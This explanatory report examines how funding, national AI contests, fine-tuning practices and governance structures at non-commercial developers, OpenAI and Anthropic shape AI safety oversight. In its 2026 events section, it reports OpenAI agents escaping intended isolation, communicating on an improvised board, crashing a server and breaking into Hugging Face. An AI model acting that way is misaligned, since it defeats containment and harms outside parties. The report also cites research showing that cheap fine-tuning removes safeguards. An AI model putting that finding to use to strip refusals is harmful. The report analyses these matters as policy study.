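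Ai2's influence on post-training came more from publishing a method that others could copy and discuss than from staying ahead. In 2024 Lambert's team set out to beat Meta's own post-training of Llama 3, starting from the same base model. The paper on the result, Tülu 3, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks the model's answers, the kind of training that the Swiss team used on Apertus. Lambert admits that Ai2 was then too slow to react to reasoning models, despite having done similar work.

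Lambert thinks people overstate his part, but he credits public writing with much of the effect, since work that nobody hears about has almost no value to anyone else. He also benefited because many senior scientists had joined commercial labs and stopped publishing, which left room for younger researchers who published their work.

This account comes from someone with an obvious stake in the answer, and it does not show how much the field would have lost without Olmo. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that spending money on a mid-sized model can help researchers more than the model's benchmark scores suggest. Ai2 also estimates that in some cases 82% of the effort of training a model goes into experiments rather than the final model. Companies usually keep the results of those experiments to themselves, but other developers can learn from Ai2's and avoid repeating them.

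Lambert is much less optimistic about the near future. He believes fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. This is a particular worry for safety because outside researchers who want to see from start to finish how a model learns to refuse may increasingly be studying methods that the leading labs no longer use.

### How the money shapes safety work

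Grants suit work with a clear end. A funder can see that a developer has published a paper or launched a model, but it is harder to see that a team spent two years looking for new flaws in a released model. When Farhadi left Ai2, he cited more than 300 models and other releases with over 33 million downloads. Mustafa Suleyman, his new boss at Microsoft, praised Ai2 for releasing more than 100 models in one year. A team of 200 could hardly keep retesting all those models against new attacks, and none of Ai2's main funders is known to pay for this work.

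The NSF's exclusion of maintenance is the clearest case of this problem. If someone discovered in 2031 that an OMAI model gave dangerous advice about handling a chemical, Ai2 would need staff to investigate, and computing time to retrain the model and check that the fix had not broken something else. The original grant could not pay for this work, because it would have ended by then, and the programme excludes maintenance anyway.

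Fixed allocations of computing time create a similar difficulty. If 82% of a project's computing goes on experiments, the project needs about five and a half times as much computing as its final training run uses. A team with 10 million GPU hours would use 8.2 million on experiments and 1.8 million on the final model, with nothing left for later tests. It could reserve some hours, but it would have to give up experiments that would improve the model in order to keep time for testing attacks that nobody has invented yet. A commercial lab faces the same choice, but it can usually buy more computing power or take some from another project.

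It is unclear how much this limits safety testing in practice. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a small reserve of computing time could cover many rounds of standard evaluations. A developer needs more computing to test every intermediate version, run long agent tasks or train altered copies of the model to see how easily someone could misuse it. These tests also matter more as models become more capable.

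Staff turnover may be a bigger problem than a lack of computing time. Universities exist partly to train people who then leave, and the NSF makes student training a condition of its grant. A doctoral student who built the refusal data for a model may be gone by the time someone finds a way around its refusals. Ai2 has lost permanent staff too. Full openness reduces the problem because the data, code and training logs remain available. A successor at Ai2 can use them to reconstruct much of what the original team did, and so can an outsider, who would not have access to them at a closed lab.

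European public funding also favours building AI. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that large sums go to computing and model training while comparatively little goes to preparing society for misuse. It also argues that research on safeguards for open-weight models is underfunded, including work on making refusals harder to remove. Staff are scarce too, with fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy in Europe. A public developer that wants a safety team has to recruit from the same small pool as its own training team and companies that can offer higher salaries.

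The best counterargument is that non-commercial developers have no sales deadline. Clark says Ai2's nonprofit status lets it spend time on problems that need sustained attention, even if they have no short-term payoff. For example, Lambert says Ai2 wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but missed the date, which gave it the chance to train a bigger model. A company with customers waiting and a rival about to launch might have released what it had.

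But according to Lambert, Ai2 used that extra time to make the model larger. A developer without customers can delay a release for safety but doesn't have to, and its staff may prefer to spend the extra months on something else. Funders can also set deadlines. OMAI's first model has a target date, and an institute that has to win funding one proposal at a time will want results to show before the next one.

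Non-commercial developers' funding probably helps most before release, when it lets them delay a launch, and is most of a hindrance afterwards, when someone has to keep monitoring the system. A funder could fix much of the later problem fairly cheaply by setting aside part of each grant for testing and repairs in the years after launch.

### Dependence on commercial suppliers

Few of these developers are independent of the companies they offer an alternative to. Nvidia supplies slightly more than half of OMAI's $152 million, and the project runs on Nvidia's B300 systems and software. Supermicro supplies equipment, which Cirrascale Cloud Services manages (Ai2, 2025). The Swiss state owns the Alps supercomputer, but the machine's AI chips also come from Nvidia. OpenEuroLLM's partners include AMD Silo AI, which belongs to AMD, an American rival of Nvidia.

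Nvidia has good commercial reasons to support open models. Demand for chips grows when more developers train more models, and a supplier has little interest in one lab dominating the market. Its support is therefore fairly dependable for now, and there is no sign that it has interfered with Ai2's decisions about safety or release. Under the NSF's rules, the nonprofit should also normally keep ownership of what the grant builds, so a supplier could not easily take existing machines back. The greater risk is that Ai2 will need new chips when those machines are out of date, and it does not have enough money of its own to buy them.

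Dependence on corporate support could also affect safety in less direct ways. A developer that needs Nvidia's next donation might hesitate to argue for slower growth in AI computing, even if its own research supported that position. Google's funding to extend a Google weather model is small next to Ai2's budget, but a few such gifts can determine which projects get staff. Outsiders would find either effect difficult to detect because neither would show up as a broken promise or an unsafe release.

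Some non-commercial developers also use commercial models in training. Tülu 3 started from Meta's base model, and its developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some training examples and to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-4o's tendencies, including which requests it refuses, could therefore carry over into Tülu 3, even though Tülu 3's developers publish everything. Outsiders can read the examples GPT-4o produced, but they cannot find out why it produced those and not others.

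Developers can reduce some of these ties. Ai2 trained DR Tulu 2 entirely in simulated search environments that it says researchers "fully own". Hardware is much harder to replace, particularly in Europe. By CFG's figures, Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States.

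## Local firms and national language models

Many alternatives to the commercial labs' models come from local firms. Like the commercial labs, these firms have investors, but they sell something different and depend far more on a single government.

### What a local firm sells

Few local firms can offer the most capable model available. They compete by handling the national language well, promising to keep customers' data in the country, and being a supplier the state is willing to hire. Sarvam's work on Aadhaar, India's national identity system, involves all three. The agency that runs Aadhaar announced in March 2025 that Sarvam would provide voice services in Indian languages, using models on the agency's own isolated servers. A lab that offers its best models only through its own servers could not take that contract.

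South Korea is deliberately creating this kind of demand. A presentation by Kim (2025) of the National Information Society Agency (NIA) lists the leading public-sector projects as welfare and employment, tax administration, and drug approval.

A government can be both a customer and a sponsor of local AI firms. Being a customer could help safety, because a government that uses a model in its tax offices has a reason to look for faults and can threaten to stop paying. But it also wants its national champions to succeed. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry declined to publish the detailed scores from its AI contest, to avoid harming the companies, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). The ministry also needs some of these companies as suppliers. It is spending about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on 13,000 AI chips and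 placing them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

A small market makes safety work more expensive per user. If a thorough round of testing costs $5 million, a lab with 500 million users pays one cent per user, and a firm with 5 million users pays a dollar.

A local firm is also more exposed to public opinion and law in its home country. OpenAI could leave South Korea and keep most of its business, but Naver could not. Naver therefore has strong reasons to avoid leaking Koreans' personal data or getting Korean history wrong. It has much less reason to worry about someone abroad using one of its open-weight models for fraud.

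### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025 (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt). It aimed for at least 95% of the performance of leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists four selection criteria, none of them about safety: technical capability and experience, quality of the goals, quality of the strategy and technology, and expected impact. The ministry praised the teams for planning to train models from scratch and for letting other companies use them commercially.

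The teams were to share 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The support included training data and, for three of the teams, either 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips or 512 of the newer B200s. SK Telecom and Naver had to wait for chips because they were renting theirs to the project. Every six months the ministry would evaluate the models and drop a team. For teams that would lose their computing power if dropped, this deadline is probably at least as pressing as a product launch.

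In the first round, in January 2026, safety was a small part of one of the scored tests. DigitalToday reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. NIA ran a test worth ten of the benchmark points, which covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. The country's AI Safety Institute helped with the reliability and safety parts.

LG won the round, and the ministry eliminated NC AI, which had a low benchmark score. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the ministry decided that its model was not home-built and removed it too.

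The ministry's definition required a team to do everything itself, from designing the model to pretraining it. Teams could use open-source code but had to start from untrained weights. Naver had taken its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. These encoders turn images and sound into a form a language model can process. Critics had noticed that Naver's vision encoder closely resembled one from Alibaba. Naver replied that it could switch to its own encoder later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. A ministry official said teams should do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience".

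Two other teams survived similar accusations. On 1 January, the head of a rival start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, citing a 96.8% similarity between some parameters. The next day Upstage held a public session and disclosed its whole training record, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* describes, and the accuser later apologised. Others pointed out similarities between SK Telecom's model and one from DeepSeek. SK Telecom said the similarities were only in the code for running the model. The evaluators criticised how both teams had credited their sources, but did not eliminate either team for it.

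The home-built rule has a security purpose. The ministry wanted South Korea to be able to run and change its models in any situation, without foreign interference or leaks of state secrets. The rule also means that someone in the country knows what went into pretraining. But it does not affect whether a model helps a user commit a crime. There is no sign that the contest has eliminated any team over safety, though it has eliminated one for using foreign encoders.

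After an extra call, the start-up Motif Technologies joined the three remaining teams for the second round, which ended in August 2026. Motif came last, objected, and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry then published them, and *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim Hyun-ah, 2026) gives them in full.

| Test | Maximum | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
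| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | LG, 7.8 |
| NIA benchmark, including safety | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | Motif, 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | LG, 29.5 | Motif, 27.1 |
| AI start-up chief executives | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | Motif, 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | Motif, 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | SK Telecom, 70.6 | Motif, 65.8 |

The NIA benchmark covered eight areas, including safety and "social safety". If all eight had counted equally, these two would have been worth a combined 3.75 points out of 100. The real weights must have differed somewhat, because SK Telecom got more points than Upstage despite a lower raw total. SK Telecom finished 4.8 points ahead of Motif, so with equal weights it could have scored zero on both safety areas and still advanced, unless the expert panel had marked it down. Motif would have stayed in fourth place, behind LG's 69.0, even with full marks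 on the entire NIA benchmark. Teams therefore had very little reason to spend their last month before the evaluation on safety.

Usability and reputation counted for much more. The user tests showed participants the companies' names, and Motif argued that people favour brands they know. The ministry's reason was that users could identify a model from its answers anyway, according to Lee Na-yeon's (2026) ZDNet Korea report on the contest's third evaluation.

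The benchmarks had problems too. An iNews24 report on benchmark tuning (Seo, 2026) describes claims that AfterQuery, an American data company, approached contestants in July with data and methods for raising their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But Artificial Analysis has access only to a model's answers, so it cannot check how a team trained the model. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if a foreign index counts for more than 20–30% of the score, the national budget will end up being spent on optimising for a foreign leaderboard. He also wanted usability scores to be based on measures such as response time, running costs and results from public-sector trials instead of people's impressions, according to another iNews24 report (Seo, 2026). These changes would make the contest fairer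 but would not give safety more weight.

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now competing in the third round, with chips worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry also plans a separate programme for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the new programme would help South Korea respond to cybersecurity threats, among other things. In late November the agency that runs the contest said the third evaluation would keep the same framework, with deeper expert reviews and fairer user tests, but none of these changes gives safety more weight.

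Some safety work happens outside the contest's scoring. In December 2025 the ministry published the country's first state safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), but both were more than a year old by then. When Money Today (2026) asked whether South Korea would start testing models before release, the ministry did not answer. LG's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) includes safety among its eight headline results, and LG did relatively well on safety in the second round. So a firm may work on safety for its reputation or its customers, even when the contest hardly rewards it.

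### India's subsidies

India gives its developers similar help without a knockout contest. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a little over ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion) for five years. The mission invites proposals and gives the teams it chooses subsidised time on shared chips. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam from 67 applicants to build a national model, with 4,096 H100 chips for six months, four times as many chips as a Korean team could get. It later chose the start-ups Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. The government also supports BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, a public university.

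The government asked Sarvam for a model that could reason, work fluently in Indian languages and serve the whole population. As in South Korea, local control was central, and Sarvam promised to build and run the model in India with Indian staff. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

The mission puts safety in a separate strand called Safe and Trusted AI, which pays for research on subjects such as bias and deepfakes. This probably produces better safety research than awarding a few points for safety in a contest would. But a university's grant for work on deepfakes doesn't require Sarvam to test its own model. The government also announced that it had chosen Sarvam without publishing scores like South Korea's, so outsiders can't tell how much safety counted.

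### Building on someone else's model

Most countries can't afford thousands of chips for each team. It is cheaper to train an existing open-weight model further on text in the local language. South Korea's contest doesn't allow this, but it is common among developers elsewhere. Sarvam did it in May 2025 with Sarvam-M, which is based on a model by the French company Mistral.

Training a finished model further costs far less than training a new one. Apertus used about 6 million GPU hours for its final training run and perhaps 10 million including experiments, which Sanders and Schneier value at $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices. For a model of a given size, the computing needed is proportional to the amount of training text. Training a finished model of the same size on another 100 billion tokens, rather than the original 15 trillion, would therefore take about 40,000 GPU hours,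 or $240,000 to $400,000 at the same prices.

A developer on this route can also change its base model whenever a better one appears. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, then built the second version on Meta's Llama 3, the third on Google's Gemma 2 and a newer Llama, and the fourth on Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen. It later adapted Apertus. Its collection of Southeast Asian text remains useful with each new base model, but its safety testing is harder to reuse because each base has its own refusals and gaps.

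Typhoon, from the Thai financial group SCBX, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, a national research centre, both include versions built on Llama 3. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes both developers as filling gaps that mainstream models had left in Thai and the Nordic languages. Better performance in local languages is the main argument for further training, but in the same study GPT-4o did better than Typhoon on questions about Thailand and better than the Nordic model on questions about Norway.

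Further training can also remove safeguards without anyone intending it. A model's refusals depend on the same parameters as everything else it does. When a developer trains it on Thai news and Thai questions with helpful answers, the training program changes those parameters to make such text more likely. If none of the new examples contains a refusal, nothing in the process preserves the old ones, and the model may start to answer requests that it used to decline. (If the developer starts from a base model with no post-training, there are few refusals to lose, and it has to teach them itself.)

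*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safeguards, though less. The second result matters more for national models, because a team that only wants to improve a model's Thai has no obvious reason to suspect that it has also changed how the model responds to a question about explosives.

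A team can prevent much of this by mixing refusals in the local language into its new training data and then retesting the model. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either Typhoon or the Nordic model. The developers may have taken undocumented measures, but users have no way to know. Chae and colleagues also note that Naver, LG, Mistral and Alibaba described safety measures in their technical reports, but that it is unclear whether these carried over to later versions.

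In practice, whoever last trained a modified model is responsible for it. Meta tested Llama 3 but not the Typhoon models built from it, and Meta's licence makes people who use or redistribute Llama 3 bear the risks of doing so. Only the last developer has the final weights before release and can decide not to publish them. But this developer often has the fewest staff, and it may not know enough about the original model to predict what its own training will break.

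Undisclosed data does the most harm here. AI Singapore can't search Google's or Alibaba's training data for the source of a bias or a dangerous piece of knowledge, so it can only test for faults it already suspects. It also can't reuse their undisclosed post-training examples. With a fully open base model such as Apertus, it could translate the original refusal examples and include them in its own training.

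Adapting an existing model is cheaper than training a new one and could also produce a safer model. A small team that starts from scratch has to train in every refusal itself. A team that starts from a well-tested model inherits the work of a much larger staff and can spend its time repairing what further training damaged. That advantage depends on the team checking for damage. A government could make such a check a condition of its funding, and the check would cost far less than training a new model.

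## Who can overrule the developers

Safety conditions on government funding achieve little unless someone can stop a developer from going ahead. The economic case for public ownership also depends on having such an overseer. Nearly all developers decide for themselves when to release a model, and whether anyone can overrule them depends only loosely on who owns them. The clearest formal power to halt a release belongs to a committee at OpenAI, a commercial lab.

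### Public and academic bodies

Ministries control public developers mainly through money and appointments. A minister can set goals, replace a director or end a programme. Ordering a university not to publish something is much harder, because most democracies give universities legal independence to keep ministers out of research. The Apertus team, for example, doesn't need government approval for a release.

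Parliaments have even less direct control. The Swiss parliament sets funding for the federal institutes of technology four years at a time, so a member who objected to a model could ask questions about it but would have little funding to withhold until the next budget. Audit offices usually check afterwards whether a public body spent its money legally and well. The European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's AI programme in 2024 and called for stronger governance and more, better-focused investment. Auditors could also check whether a publicly funded model was safe, but they would need people who know how to test one.

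Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request documents from public bodies. These requests can't delay a model's release, but they could reveal whether anyone on the team had argued against it. Developers don't usually publish such objections, even when they publish all their data and code. The laws generally don't cover private charities such as Ai2.

University ethics committees can forbid a study outright, but they review research on human subjects, which US federal rules define as research that involves interacting with living people or using identifiable private information about them. A committee would examine a study that paid fifty people to chat with a model, but usually not the publication of the model's weights. Under the same rules, committees should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. Fraud committed with a released model would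 probably count as such an effect, so a committee that considered misuse might exceed its remit.

Grant reviewers can ask broader questions. Since 2020, Stanford University has made some AI grants conditional on a review of the project's risks to society. Such a review can improve a research plan, but it happens before the model exists, so it can't catch faults in the finished model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that funders require developers to give auditors access, keep every version of a model available for testing, and separate whoever runs the computers from the developer under audit. Outside testers of commercial models often can't confirm that they have the version the public uses, and the company can withdraw their access. A new auditing institute, AVERI, has proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough to support an international treaty.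 Tan and colleagues put most private arrangements at the lowest level and think public projects could start at the third or fourth. Setting these requirements through funders is probably the most practical way to create an overseer without giving ministers control over research, but it is still a proposal.

There seems to be no documented case of a ministry, parliament, audit office, information request, ethics committee or grant reviewer stopping or changing a public or academic developer's model release. South Korea's science ministry came closest when it removed Naver from its national contest, but that decision concerned foreign components and didn't prevent Naver from releasing the model. Academic developers have sometimes reversed their own decisions. In March 2023, Stanford researchers took down a public demonstration of their Alpaca model within days, citing its cost and its weak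 content filters.

Oversight bodies could have more influence than the public record suggests, because an official who raises a concern privately before a launch may leave no trace in it. But a developer that expects no one to block its release has less reason to prepare a convincing safety case.

One further check on Apertus is its main public host, a separate nonprofit called the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs the model on donated computers. The host could stop offering the model if it proved dangerous, but could not recall downloaded copies.

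### When the owner wants something else

State ownership makes a developer accountable to the public only if the public can hold the state to account. Abu Dhabi's rulers support MBZUAI, which has published more about its models than almost any commercial lab. But the national legislature of the United Arab Emirates can only advise, and the government restricts the press, so neither legislators nor journalists could readily stop the rulers if they wanted to keep the next model secret.

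A state that owns an AI developer might have military reasons to overrule it. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government body, makes the Falcon models and also researches directed energy and autonomous robots, both of which have obvious military uses. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed nonprofit, on its export blacklist, alleging that it had developed large models for defence purposes. The academy disputed the decision. Whether or not the allegation is true, a state that both owns a developer and runs an army is poorly placed to judge military uses impartially.

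A state can also change a model in ways that many users would consider harmful. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel et al., 2026) cites reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square and repeats government positions. Its developer is a private company, so this censorship comes from the state's power over companies in general. State-backed Chinese institutes have even less room to resist the government.

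Tan and colleagues accept that special interests could capture public AI projects, but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples are good evidence that governments can build difficult things, but weaker evidence that they will build them in the interests of everyone affected. The US military created GPS for its own purposes and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000.

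### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest investors), and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission.

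OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had clear legal authority to remove him, but the staff could take the company's value elsewhere by leaving. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to this episode.

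OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have left its nonprofit with no more control than a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge.

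Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation. The foundation owns about 26% of it and Microsoft 27%, by the figures in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, but a special class of shares gives the foundation alone the right to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out several further conditions:

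- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money or any other interest.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend all the company's board meetings.
- The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, sell control of it or give up the right to appoint its directors.

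The last condition gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but not a veto. The attorney general can also hire experts for the investigation at the foundation's expense. No public developer discussed so far has an overseer with comparable powers over a release.

The main objection is that the same people control both organisations. As of September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the foundation, but had not done so when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its progress in September. The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own. Without staff of its own, the committee has to rely on the company for most of what it knows about a model.

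In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified in court that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody resisted. This is the best evidence that a body at least partly outside the company has changed the release of a leading model. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell whether it has ever insisted on something the company strongly opposed.

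Kolter was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million and accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury did not decide whether the restructuring had betrayed the original mission, Fortune (2026) notes, and Musk said he would appeal. The case left OpenAI's structure intact but brought out the testimony about delays, which OpenAI had not volunteered in any detail.

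### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic set it up because the company was never a charity, so it had no existing nonprofit to put in control, and because its status as a public benefit corporation gives the public no way to remove a director who ignores the company's stated purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was due to gain the power to elect a majority in stages.

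The trust reached that majority in April 2026, Anthropic announced, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But one of the trust's four seats later fell vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. In early October 2026 the trust's appointees therefore could not outvote Amodei and the other shareholder-elected directors.

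Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public added more checks and balances. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens such a sale in the United States, is dated 26 October. Under the plan, the seven founders would jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. Ordinary investors would have almost no say. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more ordinary shares would not dilute the founders' majority while their special share lasts.

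The board also has a partial check on the trust. If the trust wants to appoint or remove one designated director out of its four, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on that committee, so a senior manager can help block a director chosen to oversee her. The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that employees with valuable shares won't reliably side with a board against popular management, though they might side with the trust in such a vote.

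| | OpenAI's foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint | All | Four of seven |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None that Anthropic has described |
| Financial stake | About 26% of the company | None |
| Terms | Main conditions are public | Outline is public, trust agreement is not |
| Special role for a state | Two attorneys general get notice of major changes | None |

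OpenAI's committee can act on a particular model, whereas Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing. But the OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion, while Anthropic's trustees would face no such loss.

But the trustees may have other ties to the company. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected his earlier decisions. Still, a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, and it would be easy to write a rule barring trustees from such jobs for several years after they leave the trust.

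Nobody outside can fully assess the trust because its rules are secret. A Wall Street Journal report, translated as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic's description mentions only a right to be notified of certain ones. According to that description, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote, outside investors would need their support, so the trust would be well protected against impatient investors but less so against the founders.

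### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's arrangement faced a severe test in the summer. Its AI agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, although the company had meant to isolate them. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

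Not For Private Gain, which compiled this sequence of events, could not establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The company also paused some training and testing as its next model, GPT-6 Astra, approached a critical level of hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents in this incident did their damage before any release. The committee can also review safety practices during development, but a part-time committee without staff can hardly follow thousands of test runs. A public developer would have the same gap in oversight if its only safeguard were a final approval before publishing the weights.

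Anthropic's most notable act of restraint came from its management. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making AI more capable.

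The delay is costly for a company that needs investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The founders' voting power probably made the delay easier, since investors can't vote them out, but it would also let them cancel the delay. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, so it provides little evidence about whether the trust could have forced one on unwilling managers.

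The effect on the whole field is also small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5–7% of six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals have made no matching promise. An overseer who controls one developer can make its models safer but can do little to change the pace of a race among several leading developers.

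Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI tried to apply pressure by leaving. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

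OpenAI's reply is partly true, given its pause over the summer, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about culture. An overseer needs people inside the company who will report bad news early. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Departures can draw public attention to a problem, as Coxon's did, but they also remove people who might have told the safety committee about the next one. Neither resignation is known to have stopped a release. The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 worked because most of the staff joined in.

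### Pressure from customers, insurers, courts and the press

Commercial labs also answer to people with no formal role in their governance. Business customers push for reliability, as the economic model predicts, but some may also want fewer safeguards. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on military uses of its models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that reminders of Anthropic's public mission, such as this dispute, could lead some investors to value its shares less.

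Insurers could push more consistently towards safety, because they lose money when something goes wrong. They can charge a careless company more or decline to cover it. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion leaves a lab or its customers to pay for any damage, which may encourage caution, but it also removes insurers' reason to inspect the lab's safety work. Governments often carry their own risks instead of buying insurance, so insurers may never question many public developers about safety.

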